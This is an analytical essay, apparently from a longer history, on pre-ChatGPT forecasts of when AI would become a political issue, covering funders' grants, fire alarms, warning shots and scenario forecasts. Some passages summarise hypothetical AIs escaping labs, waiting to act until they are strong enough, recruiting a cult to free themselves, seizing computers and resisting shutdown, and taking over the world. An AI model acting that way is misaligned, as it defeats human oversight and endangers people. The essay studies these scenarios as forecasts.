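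Brundage had joined OpenAI by then, and in the same interview he withdrew part of his 2017 guide. He had separated short-term issues, such as driverless cars, from long-term ones, such as losing control of very capable systems. He now called that distinction "super overblown". He thought it came from excessive confidence that AI would be no big deal until it suddenly became a huge one, whereas the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change. If change was gradual, the same officials might deal with both sets of issues using some of the same tools, and politicians could have reason to take an interest before any breakthrough, though Brundage did not say when they would.

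80,000 Hours also published a guide to working for the US government that year. Karnofsky had tested his views on 25 AI researchers, but 80,000 Hours consulted people inside government, including three senior officials and three congressional staffers. According to its summary, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, there was room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day allow them to work on" the areas that mattered most, a phrase that gives no date.

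The July 2023 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* leaves out "one day" and explains where a number in the hundreds could come from. According to the guide, at least 20 senior officials ought to understand advanced AI, and if each newcomer has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, about 200 people need to start. The result is the same whether the decisions come in five years or thirty, provided the 200 have time to be promoted.

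### Muehlhauser's two accounts

Luke Muehlhauser, who as MIRI's director had asked in 2013 whether elites would cope with AI, later ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants and investigated the CSET grant. In 2020 he described the programme in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which opens with a story about being ready.

As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. The resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve. It is a rather awkward model for preparing years ahead, because the foundations were responding to a crisis that was already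 front-page news and did not have to guess when senators would become interested.

Muehlhauser expected advanced AI capabilities "in the coming decades" but did not say when politicians would take up the subject. He wrote that few people working on AI governance shared his interest in transformative AI because such issues were speculative, lay "beyond the planning horizon of most actors" and might be impossible to make progress on until later. This implies that in 2020 he thought most institutions were not yet ready to consider transformative AI, though he was describing specialists and did not mention legislators or voters.

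He was also unsure what to ask governments for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase it by handing the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that nobody knew whether achieving a goal would help or hurt, and he showed with an example how much it matters to a donor. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. Now add a 20% chance that the grant causes 100 units of harm:

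(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units.

Each unit now costs $50,000, so the grant may no longer be worth making even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in technical research on AI. It gave him a reason to avoid campaigning for laws, regardless of whether politicians were listening.

Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) comes closer to giving a date. ("Longtermist" describes people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future.) It describes an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. Muehlhauser thought that if one occurred before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He called this a guess and did not argue for it.

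His range is about decisions, but he must also have expected some elite attention by the time crunch time began. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the decisions, alongside large technology companies and perhaps a few chip firms, and officials have to attend to a decision to make it. That attention could have started years earlier. It could also have stayed very narrow, with public salience in a country near zero throughout crunch time, because security officials often work in private and his list includes neither legislatures nor voters.

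The range is also wide. A 25-year-old who took Muehlhauser's advice in 2021 would be 29 at one end and 64 at the other. He suggested spending many years building credibility and studying the problem, to be useful once people understood it better. 80,000 Hours gave similar advice around the same time in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. The organization thought powerful and transformative systems might arrive in the next few decades, and told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government worked and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal".

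### Research on mass politics

The funders said little about the general public, but some of the researchers they supported did study it. An early paper by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, discusses what good policy would look like if machines came to outperform people at almost everything. Brundage recommended it as a general framework for evaluating long-term policy. It gives no date for when AI would get political attention, and a date would add little, since the criteria for good policy stay the same whether governments take up the issue in five years or fifty.

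Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) treats the politics of AI as a subject in its own right. Dafoe reported that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategically important areas in the coming decades. Some of his questions for researchers concerned domestic and mass politics, including how public opinion on AI might develop. He pointed out that public opinion had strongly influenced policy on nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two technologies that the public turned against even though many experts supported them. He posed these questions for others to study and did not predict when AI would become a mainstream political issue.

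He and the political scientist Baobao Zhang then collected some evidence for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), using a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov ran in June 2018. Of these, 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI or robots needed careful management. Zhang and Dafoe also listed 13 problems that AI might cause for governments and companies, such as invasions of privacy, cyber attacks and faked content online. Each respondent rated five of them, chosen at random, on how likely each was to affect many people within ten years and how important it was to manage. On average, respondents rated all 13 as important to manage.

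Ratings like these measure concern rather than salience. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask whether any of the problems mattered more than wages or healthcare. They came closer to measuring salience when they had people rate harm from AI alongside other global dangers, but respondents did not have to choose among them. They also did not ask respondents whether AI would affect their vote, or when they expected politicians to act. The survey is a useful baseline for concern in 2018, but it provides very little evidence of how close AI was to becoming an election issue.

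It did record when the public expected advanced AI. In 2018, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Karnofsky, by contrast, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, although the two definitions differ. The public's expectation was not enough to make AI a political priority, and Gallup's list of the country's most important problems still had no category for it in 2026. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before YouGov asked it, and an estimate made on the spot need not affect a person's other beliefs or actions.

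### What the documents say about timing

The table compares the main documents on funding and careers. The third column is an interpretation, and the fourth gives the words behind it.

| Document | Stated capability timeline | Implied timing of political attention | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Some already; intense when transformative AI is close | "many people will be intensely aware" |
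| Brundage, 2017 | Human-level AI unlikely very soon, but sudden advances possible | No date; practical policy work becomes critical only after some years | "It will likely be years" |
| Open Philanthropy on CSET, 2019 | None | No date; grows if AI keeps improving quickly | "demands for government action will become more frequent" |
| 80,000 Hours, 2019 | None in the summary | No date | "may one day allow them" |
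| Open Philanthropy on its governance grants, 2020 | The coming decades | No date; probably later | "may be intractable until a later time" |
| Muehlhauser, 2021 | None separate from crunch time | Officials are involved by the start of crunch time | "most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060" |
| 80,000 Hours, 2021 | The next few decades | No date; newcomers have some years to learn | "In the first few years of this path" |

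### Did the funders expect attention soon?

One reading of the grants is that Open Philanthropy expected governments to take up AI within a few years and wanted people in place. Karnofsky already feared premature regulation in 2016, and the CSET page predicted growing demands for action. The pace of grants also fits this reading, since 17 of the 37 that Muehlhauser listed date from 2020, compared with 7 from 2018 and 2 from 2019. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. That added about $13 million a year to an original grant of $11 million a year, which still had more than two years to run.

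Open Philanthropy's annual spending in this area is weaker evidence of its forecasts than it looks. The funder warned that the amount varied with staff time and available opportunities. The five-year term of the first CSET grant does not reveal a forecast either, because staff explained that a new centre needs a long commitment to get started.

On the other reading, Open Philanthropy was paying for preparation without knowing when anyone would need it. The career advice strongly supports this, because telling people to spend years acquiring credibility would make little sense if the important laws were about to pass. Muehlhauser's range for crunch time extends to 2060, and his programme paid for scholarships and career advice, which keep much of their value if politicians take up the issue late. Karnofsky liked philanthropy for this kind of slow work, and he said he preferred projects useful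 in many scenarios to ones that relied on precise predictions.

Even if a grant would be useless without prompt political attention to AI, it does not show that the donor expected that attention. Open Philanthropy practised what it called "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of an occasional great success. Suppose a $55 million centre would do $1 billion worth of good if governments took AI seriously within five years, and none otherwise. A donor would come out ahead on average if the chance of that were above 5.5%, so the grant would show only that the donor thought such attention was possible.

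Both readings can also be true if they describe different kinds of attention. Officials were already interested in AI as a military and economic technology, and staff at Open Philanthropy expected that interest to grow and worried about where it would lead. But the staff seem to have been preparing for officials to take an interest in transformative AI, and the catastrophes it might cause, at some unknown date. This fits nearly everything they wrote, including their fear of regulation in 2016 and their discussion of planning horizons in 2020. It does not fit the assumption that humanity would be inattentive very well, at least in Karnofsky's case, because he expected a serious response before transformative AI arrived.

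Open Philanthropy's private records could test this better than its public statements. A 2018 memo giving a 60% chance of major American AI legislation by 2023 would support the first reading, and one calling the date unknowable would support the second. Its reasons for rejecting grants would also help, if records of them survive. "Congress won't look at this for a decade" would be a judgement about political attention, while "we don't know whether this bill would help" would be an example of Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, which is a good reason to refuse a grant regardless of timing.

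Staff plans for what to do once politicians became interested would also be useful evidence. A funder that expected this interest within five years would probably have had lobbyists, draft laws in progress and a budget it could release quickly. A funder preparing for an unknown date might have written down which signs would prompt it to start spending. If Open Philanthropy had made neither kind of preparation, its staff may not have thought much about timing, and the grants would then be poor evidence for any forecast.

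## 2016 to 2022: the events expected to bring AI into politics

Open Philanthropy and the people it advised were preparing for political attention to AI without knowing when it would come. Between 2016 and 2022, other writers on AI risk discussed what might cause it. They considered a frightening accident, an economic boom, lost jobs, competition with China, and a signal that everyone would accept as showing that general AI was close. The best-known argument was that such a signal would never come.

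### No fire alarm

Some AI researchers said in the 2010s that AGI was too distant for useful safety work and that people could start once it was closer. Yudkowsky replied in October 2017 with *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He thought they were counting on some future event to make it clear to everyone that it was time to start.

He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough. Someone reported it in the other three groups, or 38%, compared with the roughly 98% (1 − 0.25³) expected if each student had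 been as likely to act as a student alone.

Yudkowsky attributed this to people not wanting to look frightened. Each student tries to seem calm while checking the others, sees calm faces and decides nothing is wrong. A fire alarm breaks this pattern, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everybody hears it and knows everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A *fire alarm* for AI would be an event that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act on AI risk and that doing so is socially acceptable.

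He expected the evidence about AGI to stay open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Experts had also been bad at judging when a technology was close. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

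AI researchers did not seem to be any better at forecasting. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly, one naming a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it happening within 44 years. Those asked about every *occupation* gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. A reader suggested a less damning explanation, that the second group had already estimated when several individual jobs would be automated and felt bound to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them.

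According to Yudkowsky, leading scientists had said in print what would convince them that AGI was imminent:

1. They can personally see how to build it with their current tools.
2. Their own work no longer feels difficult.
3. An AI's intelligence impresses them in ways that still seem magical, for example in conversation.

He thought all three would come too late. Only people at the leading project would see how to build AGI, and only when they had nearly finished. The best engineers' work would always feel difficult, because companies pay engineers to do difficult things. He treated the third criterion as equivalent to AGI having already arrived. He concluded that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm" short of a running AGI.

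The essay says little about governments and voters, but Yudkowsky did predict that any general panic over AI would be a coincidence, "set off by a Hollywood movie" and focused on fairly trivial dangers. He also proposed a "law of continued failure". A country foolish enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of those passwords. By the same reasoning, authorities who were handling AI badly in 2017 would go on handling it badly after the next warning. This forecast is about how well governments respond, so it could be correct even if they held many hearings on AI.

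### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, agreed that people are less cautious when others are watching. But in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) she doubted that they need an alarm to overcome this, even in a fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thought alarms work mostly for ordinary reasons: they wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and staying inside would anger a school or university.

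Grace thought groups usually recognise a danger gradually. When there may be a fire, one person asks whether the others can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She gave the example of the ozone layer, where several countries banned certain chemicals after the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that they were destroying it. That report came about because a few people were already worried enough to investigate. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

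If Grace is right, evidence can help without convincing everybody, because someone afraid of sounding alarmist can point to an impressive AI system or a survey of researchers instead of relying on their own judgement. Grace thought a warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, because Hawking took responsibility for saying there was a danger.

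Grace also wrote that once a fear becomes a sign of political loyalty, people who voice it get support from their own side and don't much mind if the other side laughs. Embarrassment might therefore delay an issue's entry into politics but matter much less afterwards. She gave no dates, and she admitted that the gradual process did not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

Yudkowsky's argument holds up well as a claim that experts would not agree on how close AGI is. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, creating art and driving. AI systems have since done all of them, and no general agreement followed. The explainer gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but experts continued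 to disagree.

People kept proposing signals. In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", achievements such as reliable self-driving cars that would come well before human-level AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that this works only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI. Etzioni could not show that there would be, and Yudkowsky had already described much the same problem.

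The argument is much weaker as a forecast about politics, though Yudkowsky hardly offered it as one. Legislators can pass a law without common knowledge, because the members of a majority can vote for the same bill for different reasons. In his third criterion, Yudkowsky also assumed that an AI that seemed clever in conversation would be an AGI, or very nearly. After ChatGPT was released, a reader commented on the essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI. Evidently, a machine could seem clever to the public while researchers were still arguing about what it was.

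### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts society to larger dangers. Unlike a fire alarm, it makes people react to something an AI has done, such as trying to escape from a laboratory, rather than to what the AI's abilities imply about the future.

In March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, asked readers of the forum LessWrong which "warning shots" were most plausible. He meant events that would change the minds of a substantial share of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had previously dismissed the risk of an AI catastrophe. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it.

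Kokotajlo thought such events were not very likely. They would require an AI capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to succeed. He believed that few systems would fall in that range, and that those that did would probably realise it and wait until they were stronger.

The chance of a warning shot then depends on how quickly AI passes through that range. Suppose AI becomes frightening at 60 points on an invented scale of ability and unstoppable at 65. A warning shot could happen during a period of five months if AI gains a point a month, or five years if it gains a point a year. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore expect more warning shots than Kokotajlo did, unless the systems wait to act until they can't be stopped.

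Much simpler systems could also cause a disaster without trying to take over anything. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an "AI Chernobyl", in which an AI-powered computer virus attacks a nuclear power station. Officials would certainly notice, but they might conclude that power stations need better security and give little thought to AI. Similarly, in Bostrom's 2014 story about crashing trucks, people concluded from the accidents that smarter AI was safer.

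### Visible economic effects

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected people to become alarmed about AI even without an accident. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that is still very useful, and companies will put it to work. AI would already have begun to transform the world when the most powerful systems arrived, and he thought everyone would probably be alarmed by then. This scenario is nearly the opposite of the basement project that Yudkowsky had described in his 2011 debate with Robin Hanson.

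Christiano defined a slow *takeoff* as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so finance ministers would notice the change.

Christiano expected the gap between very powerful and extremely powerful AI to last for years, not months or decades. Political attention would have to come before that gap ended but could come long before the gap began, and he did not discuss how much earlier. He was arguing about growth and mentioned the alarm only in passing.

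Growth also might not frighten people. Voters whose incomes were rising by 19% a year might be delighted, and in Wlezien's model they would see a smaller gap between how the economy is and how it should be. A boom would probably have to hurt somebody to become a political problem, and most writers assumed it would do so by taking jobs.

### Job losses and the Yang campaign

The idea that automation would cause a political backlash was tested before ChatGPT, in Andrew Yang's campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Yang, an American entrepreneur with no political experience, argued that machines were destroying ordinary people's jobs and proposed to pay every adult $1,000 a month. He said automation had eliminated about four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in the states that gave Donald Trump the presidency in 2016, and would soon eliminate the jobs of drivers, shop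 workers and call-centre staff.

Andrew Yang came close to forecasting when AI would become a mainstream political issue. He told the *New York Times* in February 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, and that this alone would be enough to cause riots.

Yang did much better than most people expected. He qualified for all but one of the party's televised debates before he withdrew, and outlasted several senators and governors. In October 2019 a debate moderator asked the candidates about jobs lost to automation, and Elizabeth Warren blamed job losses mainly on bad trade policy. But Yang won only about 5% of first preferences in the Iowa caucuses and 3% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary, and he dropped out that night, on 11 February 2020.

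The campaign is weak evidence that job losses can't make AI a political issue, because the losses Yang predicted had not happened. American unemployment was about 3.5%, close to its lowest in fifty years, and self-driving trucks were still experimental. His result is better evidence of whether a candidate can make voters care about such losses in advance. Yang got the subject into the debates and won a devoted following, but he did not persuade many Democrats to vote on it. Even his supporters may have been drawn more by the $1,000 or by Yang himself than by fear of automation.

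The exchange with Warren suggests that AI could take time to become a political issue even after it eliminates jobs. Laid-off workers have to decide what to blame, and politicians will offer trade, immigration and greedy employers as alternatives to AI. A policy proposed as an answer to automation can also become law for an unrelated reason. Six weeks after Yang withdrew, Congress voted to send most adults $1,200 because of the coronavirus pandemic.

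### Rivalry with China

Fear of falling behind China could bring AI into politics without an accident or unemployment. James Miller suggested in 2013 that governments would take up AI for its military value. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, warned in its final report in March 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI or to defend itself against AI-enabled threats.

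The largest step came on 7 October 2022, when the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks later. Rivalry with China was the only trigger discussed in these years that had clearly led the US government to take major action before ChatGPT's release.

Security officials could act on the fear of losing an AI race through export rules, which required neither a new law nor interest from voters, so elite attention rose while public salience stayed near zero. The fear also gave officials a reason to want faster progress at home, and little reason to ask whether the winner could control what it had built.

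### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) one year at a time. He described what he thought would happen in 2022, then assumed it had happened and described 2023, and so on through 2026. He expected events to depart from the forecast quickly, and he challenged anyone who criticised it in hindsight to show him an equally detailed forecast from 2021 that had done better.

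In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022, people pay for chatbots because they are fun to talk to, though intellectuals consider them shallow. The first political use of AI is to persuade people to get vaccinated. In his forecast for 2023, "the hype is insane", investors invest heavily in new companies, and commentators argue bitterly about whether the systems understand anything. By then, almost half of the people who work on AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030. Kokotajlo mentions no hearings, laws or summits for 2023.

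In this scenario, AI becomes a political issue in 2024, as the hype is fading. The United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs. Campaigns use AI to write and test persuasive messages before a presidential election that Kamala Harris wins, and Russia uses it to produce cheap propaganda. A bipartisan movement forms against all this, but it splits between people who fear censorship and people who fear Russian interference. There are no warning shots, because the AIs make only obvious mistakes that engineers soon correct. Any effect of AI on economic growth is too small to detect.

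In Kokotajlo's scenario, researchers find in 2025 that some AIs will, in certain situations, press a button marked "kill all humans". The press covers the story excitedly, but hardly anybody is shocked, because other researchers can easily set up situations in which the AIs refuse. Kokotajlo had doubted in 2020 that warning shots would occur, but here he suggests that one could occur and persuade nobody.

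By 2026 various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but they are patchy and governments often fail to enforce them. A rule might apply to Facebook but not newspapers, or to advertisers but not political campaigns. The internet has divided into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, and many Western governments can barely act. Some workers have lost their jobs to AI, though no more dramatically than in earlier waves of automation. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, and some technology bosses try to stop their chatbots from saying anything that might encourage higher taxes or stricter regulation.

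Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo on another scenario, reviewed the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Two of these mistakes are about politics. The forecast was also wrong about Harris, who lost, and, more importantly, about 2023, when governments took up AI but the scenario has only hype. Kokotajlo forecast the technology considerably better than the political reaction to it.

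The propaganda mistake matters most here because propaganda turns AI into a political issue in Kokotajlo's story. He reviewed the piece after ChatGPT came out and said he had become a bit less concerned about AI persuasion and wasn't sure why, but that it was too early to tell whether he had been wrong.

He also warned readers that the calm tone did not mean he thought the world had plenty of time. When he wrote it, he put the chance of AGI by about 2029 at 50%, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. In the full version, then, the main political fight over AI before the takeover is about propaganda and censorship.

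### Hobbhahn's forgotten disasters

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, used Kokotajlo's piece as a model for a longer scenario, *The next decades might be wild*, which he posted on 15 December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He wanted to see what the world would look like if transformative AI became affordable to train around 2036. The scenario runs past 2050, and he had little confidence in its details.

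In this scenario, AI becomes a mainstream political issue before 2030, but not in a form that Hobbhahn finds helpful. Officials spend their time on scams, hacking, discrimination and disputes over liability for harm caused by AI. The risk of losing control of AI rarely reaches legislators because their constituents don't care about it. "AI safety" does enter the culture wars, where the left treats it as an issue of inequality and the right as one of cybersecurity and companies' freedom. A bill requiring companies to test their systems for basic faults can pass only after politicians have added many other causes to it. By then the AI companies have as much influence as large energy companies had in 2022, and they can threaten to move abroad.

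In the 2030s the public demands regulation, much as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments respond with laws that improve their poll ratings but achieve almost nothing else.

The disasters also come in the 2030s. Hackers steal an AI that designs medicines and publish it. Somebody uses it to make a lethal germ, which they release at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die, and the outbreak ends only because the germ kills its victims faster than it can spread. Within a week the news is covering other stories, and no country passes a major law. Another AI tries to start a cult whose members will break into its data centre and free it. A medical AI seizes extra computers and resists attempts to switch it off until people destroy the building. The public forgets such events as quickly as it forgot oil spills in the 2010s.

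The philosopher Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, so a spill may upset them without making them expect many more. Harm from AI would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming substantially more powerful every year, so he expected it to alarm people far more.

Oil spills are also an odd choice for Hobbhahn's purpose. News coverage can fade within weeks while legislators continue to work on the subject, so the public's short memory does not show that nothing will happen. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, long after the story had left most front pages.

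Schubert's objection is strongest for the first few disasters. By the 2030s in the scenario, people have lived with capable AI for a decade and strange incidents happen all the time, so the technology is no longer new. People might have got used to these incidents, as drivers have got used to road deaths. But it is hard to see them getting used to one that kills 1,000 people and shows that a similar germ could kill up to two billion, or to see why voters who want AI companies regulated as strictly as banks would ignore it. Hobbhahn's reasons for thinking that people would forget were weaker than his reasons for thinking that regulation would be ineffective, which were strong and included the companies' money and the difficulty of defining AI in law.

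In April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note that his timelines now looked too long and that he expected many of the events he had forecast for the 2030s to happen before 2030. He did not say in the note whether he expected politics to speed up as well.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Schubert coined the term *sleepwalk bias* for the tendency, when forecasting a disaster, to underestimate how much people will do to avoid it. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and the expectation that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Schubert thought most of these disasters could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent them.

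He suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. "This will be a catastrophe unless somebody acts" is a warning, but people often shorten it to "this will be a catastrophe", which sounds more urgent. That prediction can prove false if people believe it and act to prevent the catastrophe.

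In a later addition, Schubert asked when people do sleepwalk into disasters. Some of the conditions he considered affect whether people see the danger in time, and others affect whether they can then do anything about it. He guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between cases, and so sometimes underestimate sleepwalking but more often overestimate it.

Readers pointed out that a few well-chosen examples can't establish a bias. That would require collecting a representative sample of old warnings and checking how each one turned out. Some saw climate change as a disaster that was happening despite the warnings. Another denied that the peaceful end of the Cold War was a case of foresight averting disaster, since it had surprised nearly everybody. Schubert accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. He claimed only that forecasters, perhaps including those who study threats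 to humanity, should expect their first guess to be too pessimistic.

His idea doesn't include a trigger or a date, but if he was right, writers on AI risk would have expected governments to react later and less than they did. Kokotajlo's forecast of an uneventful 2023 fits that pattern, but the propaganda movement he predicted does not, because it was a public reaction to a problem that never grew as he expected.

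### Was a consumer product among the triggers?

None of these writers suggested that using a popular AI product would make people start to care about the politics of AI. The reader who imagined an AI Chernobyl came closest with his other candidate, a talking home robot, which he thought would make people uneasy because it seemed almost human.

Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and Hobbhahn foresaw personal assistants that would be as normal by 2030 as Google was in 2022. But in both scenarios, the political trouble comes from what governments, criminals and companies do with AI. Neither writer considered that trying a chatbot for ten minutes might change what a senator or a journalist thought was possible.

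| Trigger | Who proposed it | Implied timing of political attention | A popular consumer product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed sign that AGI is near | Yudkowsky, who denied there would be one | Not before AGI exists | No |
| A panic with no real connection to progress in AI | Yudkowsky | Any time, by coincidence | No; he suggested a film |
| Evidence and discussion that build up gradually | Grace | No date; already under way in 2021 | No, though an impressive AI system could help |
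| A warning shot | Kokotajlo in 2020, who thought it unlikely | Shortly before AI could take over, if at all | No |
| An "AI Chernobyl" or talking home robots | A reader of Yudkowsky's essay | No date | Yes, in the case of the robots |
| Very fast economic growth | Christiano | Before the most powerful AI, probably by years | No |
| Job losses | Yang | Within a few years of 2018 | No; mainly self-driving trucks |
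| Rivalry with China | Miller, and later the US commission on AI | Already under way by 2018 | No |
| AI propaganda | Kokotajlo | A movement by 2024 and patchy rules by 2026 | No; chatbots are popular but are not the main cause |
| Scams, hacking and other everyday harms | Hobbhahn | Culture war before 2030; demand for regulation in the 2030s | No; assistants are popular but are not the main cause |

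## Whether political attention was forecast separately from AI capability before ChatGPT

Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn wrote stories that put dates on AI's entry into politics, but neither gave a probability for it. By November 2022, other people were forecasting AI much more systematically, with surveys, tournaments and mathematical models. Nearly all of this work forecast what AI would be able to do and when.

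A few public forecasts from before ChatGPT were about politics. Two bloggers estimated how widely people would accept AI risk by 2023. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted when the United States would pass its first law on AI, and a forecasting platform at Georgetown University covered military spending and chip exports. No known public forecast gave a probability for when AI would matter to voters, or for when governments would take up the danger of losing control of it. Researchers and funders may have made such forecasts privately.

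### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, helped survey AI researchers in 2016 and surveyed them again in the summer of 2022. Yudkowsky cited the 2016 results in his essay on fire alarms. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur or handling telephone banking as well as a person. They gave either the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, or its chance of happening by 2026 and by 2036.

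All of these milestones are capabilities. A machine could handle telephone banking for years before any politician mentioned it.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* aimed to learn how researchers understood developments in their field, and about 17% of those contacted replied. One question touched on attention by asking how much society *should* prioritise AI safety research. Of those who answered, 69% wanted it to have a higher priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016. These answers express preferences, and somebody who wants a subject to get more attention may expect it to get less. Asking how much priority society *would* give to safety research in 2026 would have produced a forecast and added perhaps half a minute to a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

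### Cotra's model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced the most influential model of AI timelines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain as a guide. She also estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much somebody would be willing to spend on a single training run. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when that spending can buy the required computation.

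Cotra's model has no variable for political attention. She treated spending as an economic trend, although a government might pay for an enormous training run or forbid one. Her definition of transformative AI also leaves out politics. She meant software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so AI could meet the definition even if the law banned most uses of it.

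Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, mostly because of new evidence about the technology. A reader who expected politicians to notice AI shortly before it became transformative would have had to expect their attention ten years earlier too, even though no politician had done anything differently.

### Scott Alexander's forecast for 2023

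The clearest exception is the blog post *Five More Years* (Alexander, 2018), published on 15 February 2018, which listed predictions to grade five years later. Several were about capability. Alexander gave a 70% chance that AI would beat a top human player at the video game StarCraft, and an 80% chance that ordinary people would be able to hail a self-driving car in at least one American city. He separately gave a 50% chance that AI risk would feel more widely accepted as a field than it had in 2018, a 40% chance that it would feel about as accepted, and a 10% chance that it would feel less accepted.

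In the text above the list, Alexander predicted "various spectacular achievements" that nobody would be willing to treat as a sign of anything broader. He thought that if AI learned to produce pictures and even stories on request, everyone would agree that this was nothing like real art. He expected AI to improve a great deal, but worries about AI safety to occupy about the same share of the public's imagination in 2023 as in 2018.

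This is a forecast of attention with a date, but it would be hard for anyone else to score because Alexander asked how things "subjectively" felt to him. A field can also gain acceptance among scientists while voters ignore it. Alexander gave no probability for his prediction about the public's imagination. The deadline fell eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, so a slightly different date might have changed the answer. He also gave an 80% chance that he would completely miss the most important trend of the period.

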